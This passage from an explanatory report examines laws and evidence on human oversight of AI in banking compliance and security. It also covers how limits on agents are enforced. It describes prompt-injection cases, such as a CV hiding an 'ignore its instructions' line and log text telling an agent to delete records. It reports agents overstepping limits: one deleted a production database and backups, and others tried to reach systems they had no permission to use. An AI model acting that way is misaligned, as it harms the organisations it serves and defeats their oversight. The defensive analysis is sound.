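The opposing argument is that lawmakers chose which decisions need a person, and would not have listed them in Article 76 if Article 22 required a person for all the others. It is reasonable for minor steps, such as holding a payment for an hour, which Article 22 probably doesn't cover anyway. It is weaker for a long block that stops somebody paying rent. Until a court rules, a bank would be safer offering human review of any block that lasts more than a day or so, even where Article 76 doesn't require it.

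### A proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus originally included a rewrite of Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the text would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a list of permitted cases. The rewrite would also have let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have been different under that text. The text would have removed one argument against Uber, that a person could easily have reviewed the low-rating cases. Uber would still have had to show that the decisions were necessary for its contracts, offer the safeguards and inform the drivers.

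The change now looks unlikely. An early compromise draft by the member states dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the position the member states agreed in October 2026 and mentions no change to automated decisions. The European Parliament could still reopen the question.

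### Fraud tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and no entry covers banks' money-laundering detection. A model used to refuse a café owner a loan is therefore high-risk, while one used to freeze her account on suspicion of fraud is usually not, although losing the account may hurt her more.

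Staff get more protection, because AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, or helps to decide on promotion or dismissal, is high-risk. This probably includes a tool that scores purchasing managers for signs of corruption, but not one that looks for stolen passwords across all accounts, because that tool does not evaluate the employee. The high-risk entry on critical infrastructure also excludes software used solely for cybersecurity.

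The Act separately bans using only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. It allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Investigating the café owner's deposits is very different from using her age and nationality to predict that she will launder money, but a customer risk model that relied heavily on such traits would come closer to the banned practice.

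This Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a person does not have to approve each result. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The employer or other user must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

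These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the digital package because that deadline was so close, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and final adoption followed on 29 June. The new dates, reported by National Law Review, are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including staff monitoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

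The Act also does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Australia's Robodebt calculation would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing, including a single arithmetic division, so the GDPR is usually more useful than the Act to a customer wrongly accused by software.

### American supervisors guide more than they forbid

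US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. According to PPC Land, the proposed SECURE Data Act would require firms to disclose when they use profiling to make decisions about a person's healthcare, housing or job, and to let the person opt out. Software could still make these decisions about people who did not opt out.

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warns that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, exceed the authority their user intended, mishandle sensitive data or take steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, record what agents do and restrict their behaviour. The report creates no new legal duties, but a broker that ignored it could still breach the existing duty to supervise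 its business, which applies whether an employee or an agent does the work.

Banks have had guidance on models for longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to get the model changed. In 2021, banking regulators explained how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems and stressed that it did not have the force of law.

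This approach reserves a different task for people than Article 76 does. A team that did not build the alert-closing model might examine a sample of 500 closed alerts, find that 15 deserved investigation and make the bank lower its threshold. Nobody would have to approve each closure. This kind of review suits decisions made in large numbers, but it does little for a customer whose account the bank wrongly closes.

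Neither approach was written with agents in mind. In Davis Polk's *Deploying agentic AI in BSA and sanctions compliance* (2026), Kendall Howell, counsel at the law firm, links the regulatory and compliance risks of agents to the limited guidance on them. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act. With so little guidance, a bank can find out only afterwards, from an examiner or in an enforcement case, that it gave an agent too much authority.

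A US firm can face a civil penalty for a prohibited payment even if it did not know that a sanctioned person was involved. Suppose software matches the name on a payment to a sanctions list, and an agent wrongly dismisses the match as a coincidence. The firm is liable, even though no rule required a person to approve the dismissal. A bank might reasonably let an agent gather the evidence but require a person to release any flagged payment, except for the most obvious mismatches, such as a payee born forty years after the person on the list.

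US rules on suspicious activity reports (SARs) similarly make a person accountable for a bank's compliance programme without requiring that person to approve every report. A bank must put someone in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance. The regulators' examination manual describes the decision to file a SAR as inherently subjective and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process for making such decisions.

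The advice from the Five Eyes security agencies to use agents only for low-risk tasks is also guidance, so the strictest advice on agents in the US comes from bodies that cannot penalise a bank for ignoring it.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general ban on automated decisions with a set of safeguards. A firm may let software make a significant decision about someone if the firm tells them, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

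The same Act created a new legal basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which lets firms process data for purposes such as detecting crime without weighing their interest against the person's rights. A firm that relies on it may not let software alone make significant decisions. A British bank that wants to fully automate those decisions therefore needs a different legal basis, which is harder to meet.

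Money-laundering law more firmly reserves one decision for a person. Staff who suspect laundering report it to a nominated officer in their firm, who must consider whether the information amounts to knowledge or suspicion. Software can prepare the case, but the officer must make the judgment.

British regulators think existing law covers agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the data protection, financial conduct, communications and competition regulators, published a paper on agents in 2026. According to *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the forum considers the organisation that uses an agent legally responsible for it, and recommends traceable logs and points at which a person checks the work. The forum's paper, which is not a statement of policy, also raises the difficulty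 of dividing responsibility when one company builds the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. A bank can negotiate with its vendors over who pays for a mistake, but it still has its own duties to customers and regulators.

### Singapore

Singapore's general data protection law does not ban automated decisions. The country's financial regulator requires banks to have a single reference point to whom staff refer suspicious transactions, which in practice keeps people in the reporting process.

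Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, a bank must watch in real time for payments that rapidly drain a large part of a customer's account. It must either block such a payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold the payment for at least 24 hours. A bank that fails to do this may have to bear the customer's losses from certain scams.

Under this rule, the person who approves the payment is the customer, so the bank can act within seconds without hiring thousands of analysts. But a customer whom a scammer has thoroughly deceived may confirm the payment. Singapore tries to cover that case with a 2025 law that lets police order banks to restrict the account of a likely victim who refuses to believe the warnings. It is sensible for a police officer to make that decision, because the restriction overrides the wishes of someone who has done nothing wrong.

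The government published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to require human approval at important points, such as before actions that are hard to reverse. The financial regulator also proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover agents and call for human oversight.

### Required human roles compared

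| Decision | Jurisdiction | Required human role |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person | EU, GDPR Article 22 | Meaningful involvement, unless a contract, law or explicit consent allows automation with safeguards |
| Starting, refusing or ending a customer relationship, or changing the level of due diligence | EU, from 10 July 2027 | Meaningful human intervention |
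| Closing a money-laundering alert | EU, from 10 July 2027 | None specified in Article 76 |
| Suspending a platform worker's account | EU, national laws due by 2 December 2026 | A human being takes the decision |
| Monitoring and evaluating staff with AI | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Trained people who can override or stop the system |
| Detecting customer fraud with AI | EU AI Act | No high-risk oversight duty |
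| Significant automated decision about a person | UK | Human intervention on request, with tighter limits for sensitive data and for firms relying on recognised legitimate interests |
| Reporting suspected laundering | UK | The nominated officer considers the case |
| Filing a SAR | US | An accountable compliance officer, but no required approval of each report |
| Dismissing a possible sanctions match | US | None specified, but the firm is liable for errors |
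| Letting an agent act at a brokerage firm | US | None specified, but FINRA suggests considering a person in the loop |
| Releasing a payment that rapidly drains an account | Singapore | The customer confirms it, or the bank notifies the customer and holds it for at least 24 hours |
| Letting an agent take a step that is hard to reverse | Singapore | Human approval, under voluntary guidance |

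## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person stops some of the mistakes. The earlier account-closure example assumed that reviewers stop 80% of wrong closures, but that figure was invented. If real reviewers stop far fewer, approval adds a step and a delay but makes customers hardly any safer.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by freezing an innocent customer's card because the software recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss something the software did not flag, such as a money launderer with a low score.

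### Experiments with doctors and the public

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

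Pathologists in another experiment resisted the AI's advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds to agree with the AI about whether the share was above 25%. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38, a net increase of nine errors.

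The measured rate of automation bias was about 7% (38 of 560 cases). Those 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong suggestions that misled someone must be higher. Experts under time pressure did not follow wrong suggestions more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off.

Studies with language models instead test whether a doctor with AI does better than the AI alone, which should happen if reviewers are good at removing its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. The trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. An earlier trial with GPT-4 had a similar result on patient-care tasks, and the doctors who used it took longer.

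People can also trust software too little, and a reviewer who rejects correct advice may let a money launderer go. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The public followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

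The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. An investigator who can approve a recommendation with one click but must write three paragraphs to reject it has the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

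*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies of risk scores, which are closest to a bank's customer ratings, and none in four others. This evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because five of the nine studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. They judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

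The online results probably overstate the problem for compliance officers, who are experts doing a real task. But expertise alone doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch mistakes, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did badly at reading mammograms.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. These made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

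*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Suppose the software recommends closing the café owner's account. The explanation "cash activity inconsistent with business profile" only restates the accusation. If the software instead shows that she deposited $107,800 in nine days and links to her declared turnover, an analyst can compare the two figures in a minute.

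### Studies of security and compliance tasks

Few experiments test the work of compliance and security teams, and those are small. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts at two Chinese provincial securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Analysts who received AI-written evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases than those with standard tools, and finished 43.1% faster. The analysts found reports on individual claims more useful than a verdict on a whole document.

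The analysts' false-positive rates did not differ significantly, but with 14 people only a very large difference would have shown up. The experiment also measured how much good evidence helps but did not test whether reviewers can spot bad evidence.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested people on alerts from an intrusion detector. Without help, they classified 65.4% of cases correctly and took about three minutes on each, but they missed every false alarm, accepting as an attack each harmless event the detector had flagged. With an assistant that pointed out relevant features once, overall accuracy rose to 86.5% and they caught 53.8% of the false alarms. With an iterative version of the assistant, they again caught none.

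There were only 13 answers for each type of case, so 53.8% is seven out of 13. The result is still worrying for a bank, because most of its alerts are false alarms. It also shows that an assistant's design can determine whether it helps at all.

Security analysts who rely on an AI's summary may not see its mistakes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working security operations center, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model took less effort and were more readable and consistent.

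Some analysts do check the AI's suggestions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who look for crimes by the same offender frequently compared them with their traditional methods. Research cited in *REFINE* (2026) found that analysts in security operations centers mostly use language models to understand an alert and seldom to decide what to do about it. These habits are reassuring, but they are weak evidence of what analysts will do once an employer puts a recommended decision at the top of the screen.

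### Too many alerts to read properly

Spending ten minutes on each of the bank's 10,790 alerts would take about 1,800 hours, or most of a year for one person, while spending thirty seconds on each would take about 90 hours. In ten minutes, an analyst can compare the café owner's deposits with her business records and read the notes on earlier alerts. In thirty seconds, the analyst can read the score and the software's summary, and has little evidence beyond the system's own assessment.

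A hurried reviewer may dismiss the software's alerts instead of accepting them. Because 93% of the alerts are false, an analyst who dismissed all of them would be right 93% of the time and would miss all 800 criminals. *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms are a common reason people stop relying on a warning system, which psychologists call disuse.

Real teams handle enough alerts to make this a practical problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that SOC analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. *REFINE* cites studies linking overload to worse decisions about alerts.

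For banks, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an estimate by Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software against financial crime, that false positives take up about 27% of the hours of anti-financial-crime teams. This seems low if as many as 95% of alerts are false. The teams' other work could explain part of the gap, but analysts may also be clearing false alerts very quickly. If so, we can't tell from the estimate whether the alerts are obviously harmless or the analysts have stopped examining them.

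### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents create a similar problem by repeatedly asking for permission. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who adopted agents early. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information. Some reports fall into both groups.

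A typical approval request shows the command the agent wants to run but not what the command will do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that file contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask only whether to allow "this action", so users are mostly guessing. An investigator would be in the same position if a compliance agent asked "Run account_action.py?" A request that read "Freeze the café owner's card, which may reveal the investigation" would show the investigator both the action and its possible consequence.

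These reports cover only things that went wrong, so they cannot show how often users approve harmful requests. A high approval rate would not show this either, because if 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve about 99% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who build software, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so a firm should not read it as growing trust.

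*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to individual approval requests. The researchers also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that tiring supervision leads developers to approve code they do not fully understand. A SOC analyst supervising four agents at once could plausibly have the same difficulty, but nobody in these studies was doing that job.

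### What a weak reviewer does to the rule

Under the earlier rule, approval is worthwhile if the harm a reviewer prevents exceeds the cost of delay and review. In the account example, nine in ten recommendations are wrong, closing accounts without review does an average of $4,500 of harm per recommendation, and approval costs $70. The table's two middle rows use the radiologists' accuracy on wrong suggestions only as an illustration.

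| Wrong closures the reviewer stops | Harm prevented | Cost of approval | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (invented earlier) | $3,600 | $70 | $900 |
| 45.5% (very experienced radiologists) | $2,050 | $70 | $2,450 |
| 19.8% (inexperienced radiologists) | $890 | $70 | $3,610 |
| 1% | $45 | $70 | $4,455 |

A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the wrong closures is still well worth the money. If the reviewer catches 1%, approval costs $70 and saves $45, so under the rule, the software should act alone. The break-even catch rate is about 1.6%. For suspending a manager, it is 9%, because each mistake costs more but mistakes are rarer and reviews are expensive.

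The rule doesn't show that the bank can safely remove the reviewer, because it compares only two policies, and at a catch rate of 1% both result in about $4,500 of harm per recommendation. Since one recommendation in ten is right, automatic closure would make sense only if each right closure prevented more than $45,000 of harm. Otherwise, the bank should improve the review, improve the detector or stop automating closures.

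### Can a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that requiring oversight anyway causes harm, because it makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt an unreliable tool, point to the official who signs each decision as a safeguard, and blame that official when the tool is wrong.

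Green proposes instead that, before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to adopt the system. Under this approach, before closing any accounts on the software's recommendation, the bank would measure how many wrong closures its reviewers stop.

Weak review may still be better than none, since Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less often when staff played some part in them. But Green could point out that officials were still involved in nearly 10,000 wrong accusations. That looks more like officials lending their authority to a bad system than like a working safeguard.

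Another argument for human review is that an accused person deserves a hearing, whatever the effect on error rates. This is a good reason to keep a human reviewer in serious decisions even if they seldom change the outcome, but only if they have the time and authority to act on what they hear.

Under the GDPR, a merely formal confirmation does not count as meaningful human involvement. This weakens Green's objection to human review in principle but not in practice, because a regulator may take years to discover that reviewers only confirm the system's decisions. Uber was fined in 2026 after drivers complained about suspensions that began in 2018.

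Green's remedy fits banks less well than his diagnosis does. He wrote about governments, which answer to voters. A bank can hardly let the public vote on its fraud controls, partly because launderers would learn how the controls work, but its board and supervisors could still demand the evidence.

### What the Financial Stability Board expects

In its June 2026 draft of international guidance for banks, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) came close to asking for that evidence. It said that human oversight must have a tangible positive effect, and that reviewers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, recording when they override the AI and checking whether their oversight works. It also said that the people who monitor a system after launch should not be those who designed it.

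The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the draft also said watching agents in real time becomes less practical as their use spreads, because an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It still has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake, and a person who spent thirty seconds checking each step would need two and a half hours.

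The FSB described an "AI-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which software monitors the AI and people respond to its alerts. People remain accountable even when software does most of the monitoring. This saves time, but it gives the reviewer a new stream of alerts with the same risk of false alarms. If the monitoring software uses the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

The draft recommended periodic spot checks of generative AI output. For agents, it recommended human approval or dual authorisation of transactions above a certain value, and an investigation when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations. A high approval rate suggests rubber-stamping only if the system errs often, and a bank may not know how often it does.

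DIGIT's final report, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (15 October 2026), sets out 12 practices that do not bind firms or supervisors. It describes a life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The report also warns that staff may lose skills as AI takes over their work, which would leave fewer people able to recognise a wrong recommendation.

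The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version describes more intensive human oversight as critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents do not reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that agents' abilities can also change when they gain new tools or prompts. A reviewer's past experience of an agent may therefore become a poor guide.

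The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large financial firms, had also objected to the employee comparison. It told the FSB in July that firms should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, regardless of what formal review steps exist. GFMA (2026) also asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls and independent testing may work better than manual reviews that add nothing.

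Green would probably agree with the first point. The second depends on who decides what counts as low risk. A bank might classify the automatic closing of alerts as low risk because customers don't complain about closed alerts, but those alerts include the launderers it missed. In *Andrew J Devin independent response*, Andrew Devin, who responded to the consultation as an individual, proposed a test that would apply here too, which is whether a firm can produce evidence that relying on the AI was justified at the point of decision.

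### Testing the reviewers

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting cases with known answers. Suppose the bank adds to the reviewers' usual queue 50 invented account closures that should all be rejected. If they stop 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If they stop none, the true rate is probably below 6%. The bank could be confident that the rate is below 1.6%, the point at which approval stops being worthwhile, only if the reviewers missed every one of about 190 planted cases.

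The planted cases must look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them and check the others less carefully. Software must block the closure if a reviewer approves a planted case, and keep planted cases out of the data that trains the next detector. The bank should also plant realistic launderers among the alerts, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

In the 90 hours it takes to glance at all 10,790 alerts for thirty seconds each, analysts could instead examine a random sample of 540 for ten minutes each. About 40 of those would concern criminals. The bank would get a fair estimate of how often its detector is right, but the other 10,250 alerts would get no human attention. Sampling is therefore suitable for checking a system that closes alerts, but it is a poor substitute for reviewing individual account closures because it does nothing for customers outside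 the sample.

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same file without seeing the first analyst's decision or the software's recommendation. If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong closures, independently of one another, together they miss a quarter. If both have read the same misleading summary, they may miss the same half, and the second review then catches nothing new. The second analyst therefore needs the original records. A bank could afford blind second reviews for account closures, and perhaps for a random sample of closed alerts.

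Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has the most experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The protection is incomplete, because the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements after receiving wrong advice. But the firm would have a record of each reviewer's decision before and after seeing the AI's answer, and could look closely at every case in which the two differ.

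The method takes the full ten minutes per case, so the bank loses most of the time that the AI was supposed to save. It also fails, with no obvious sign, if the AI prepared the file. An investigator who reads an AI's summary of the purchasing manager's emails before deciding has already seen which emails the AI selected as important. To form an independent opinion, the investigator would have to search at least some of the mailbox without the AI.

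## How are limits on an AI system's actions enforced?

A reviewer can stop a mistake only if the agent must wait for their answer. Telling the agent to wait does not guarantee that it will, so the organisation also needs software that blocks the action until someone approves it.

Suppose a security team has an agent that handles staff accounts that may have been stolen. The agent is allowed to read the sign-in logs and end a session, which signs out whoever is using the account. It must ask an analyst before disabling an account, and it must never delete records. The team could write these rules into the agent's prompt, or it could have the company's systems enforce them regardless of what the agent does.

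### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an enforced limit

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stretch of text, and it predicts what comes next. Nothing in the model reliably separates the instructions from the material. This allows prompt injection, where someone plants text in the material and the model treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview.

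Security logs contain plenty of text that outsiders choose. Some systems record a username exactly as typed, even when the sign-in fails. An intruder could use the username box to tell the assistant that this is an authorised test and that it should delete the log entries. Compliance agents face the same risk from payment references and emails.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a website visitor could type text that the database would run as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equally complete fix. Marking outside text as data and training a model to prioritize its instructions both make attacks harder. Filtering out known phrases helps less, because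 an attacker can keep rewording the message.

Making an attack harder is not enough if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose the instruction "never delete records" holds against 99 out of 100 planted messages. An intruder who plants 200 different messages has about an 87% chance that at least one works, if each succeeds or fails independently.

A permission check outside the model does not have this weakness. When the agent asks to delete the logs, the system that stores them looks up the agent's permissions and refuses because they don't include deletion. The check doesn't use the intruder's message, so its wording makes no difference.

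But the check also allows harmful uses of permitted actions, so if the intruder's text leads the agent to end an innocent employee's session, the check will not stop it. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the agent has. An organisation that could not tolerate the result should consider whether a language model suits the task.

### The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

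Much of the official advice on these checks is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because security practices, standards and testing methods for agents are still immature. Until these mature, an organisation should assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and should put being able to undo its actions ahead of efficiency. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping the task.

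The same guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. The agencies may intend this as a backstop, since an agent that did only low-risk work would never need that approval, and they also want mechanisms that stop an agent cleared for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones by itself. They may also expect many organisations to go further than they advise.

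An AI agent that responds to stolen accounts reads sensitive sign-in logs, and if it disables the wrong account, somebody can't work. A team could instead use a fixed script, which a planted message can't manipulate as it might an agent. The script would end any session from an unfamiliar country and leave the rest to an analyst. The agent is worth the extra risk only if it makes noticeably better decisions than the script, which the team can test on past cases before letting the agent act.

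### Sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table does this for the stolen-account agent, with invented settings.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Likelihood of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account's sign-in log | Exposes an employee's movements | Low | No, but they can limit who sees the result | Alone, for the account in the alert |
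| End the account's session | The employee signs in again | Fairly high, because staff travel | Yes, in a minute | Alone, up to three times an hour |
| Disable the account | The employee cannot work | Moderate | Yes, once somebody is available | After approval |
| Delete log entries | The evidence is lost | High, because no honest case needs it | No | Never |

A bank could sort the steps in the café owner's case in the same way. Its agent might read her payments without approval, hold one payment for an hour, ask before closing the account, and be unable to delete case notes.

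An action can't be classified by its name alone, because its effect depends on the target. Disabling an accountant's account inconveniences one person, while disabling the account that runs the payroll software could leave the whole company unpaid. The settings therefore have to specify which targets the agent may act on, as well as how many times it may act. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that may read customer files and send emails can leak the files.

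The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. If planted text leads the model to classify disabling an account as harmless, it will probably also lead the model to conclude that no approval is needed. The agent can still be allowed to ask for approval more often than the rules require. The agencies also want agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person, which adds useful caution, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

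### A separate identity for each agent

A permission check has to establish who is making the request. The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it sign in as an employee, and *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that this has quickly become common. The log may then show that the employee's account opened a file but not whether the employee or the agent opened it, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out. This is especially confusing in stolen-account cases, where investigators are trying to work out who was using which account.

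The Five Eyes agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that the organisation keep a registry of agents and refuse any not listed. The organisation can then cut off one agent without locking out the analyst it works for.

Checking an agent's identity does not show whether its action is sensible, and somebody can steal that identity. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments through it in the agent's name. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, because somebody with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater rights for them. The logs look normal because the agent had the right to approve the payments and did approve them.

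### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege limits the damage when an agent goes wrong, whatever the cause. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. This is one company's account of its own failure, but an agent whose credentials could not delete a database would have failed at its task without deleting the data.

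An agent's permissions often grow because nobody removes the ones it no longer needs, but they can also be too broad from the start. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, argued at an October conference that an agent should not inherit the rights of the employee who uses it, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

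A credential also needs an expiry time. Many agents carry a key or token that works for anyone who has it, and NIST says people often leave such keys in readable files and logs. An intruder who finds a key three hours after the agent used it could still use it if it was valid for a year, but not if it expired after fifteen minutes. Newer protocols also tie a token to a secret that stays with its rightful owner, so a copied token fails even before it expires.

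NIST says the theft and misuse of long-lived tokens has been the root cause of many substantial security incidents. That is good evidence that long-lived tokens are dangerous, but it does not measure how much short-lived credentials reduce the losses that agents cause. An agent that made two requests a second could make 1,800 before a fifteen-minute credential expired, so the team also needs a limit on the number of actions.

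Tight permissions can also lead an agent to look for ways around them. NIST warns that such an agent may exploit a flaw or use a forgotten credential it finds. Least privilege therefore depends on removing old passwords and keys from the company's files, which is a much larger job than configuring one agent.

### A policy check on every call

Some systems check permissions only when the agent starts. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker compromises a connected scheduling tool and uses those stale permissions to reach account-management functions. The agencies recommend that a central service check each request against the organisation's rules as it arrives.

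For the stolen-account agent, the service could check which agent sent each request, which action and account the request names, whether an open case covers that account, how many times the agent has acted in the past hour, and whether the action has any approval it needs. If any check failed, the service would refuse the request.

The greatest advantage of a permission check over a prompt is that a team can test the check almost completely, while nobody can test a prompt against every sentence an intruder might write into a log. Suppose a company has four agents and 12 possible actions, and each request can name an account inside or outside the case, with or without approval. Software can try all 192 combinations in seconds after every change.

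Even a complete test of the enforcement service shows only that it applies the rules as the company wrote them. If those rules let an agent end any session in the company, the service will allow it. The service can also go down. If it refuses all requests during an outage, the agent can't act against an intruder, so analysts need a way to disable accounts without going through the service.

The technical standards are still developing. The OpenID Foundation has specified a common way for software to check with an outside service whether an action is allowed. NIST has published ten design principles for agent identity, one of which is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that NIST says current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

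### Approval of one exact action

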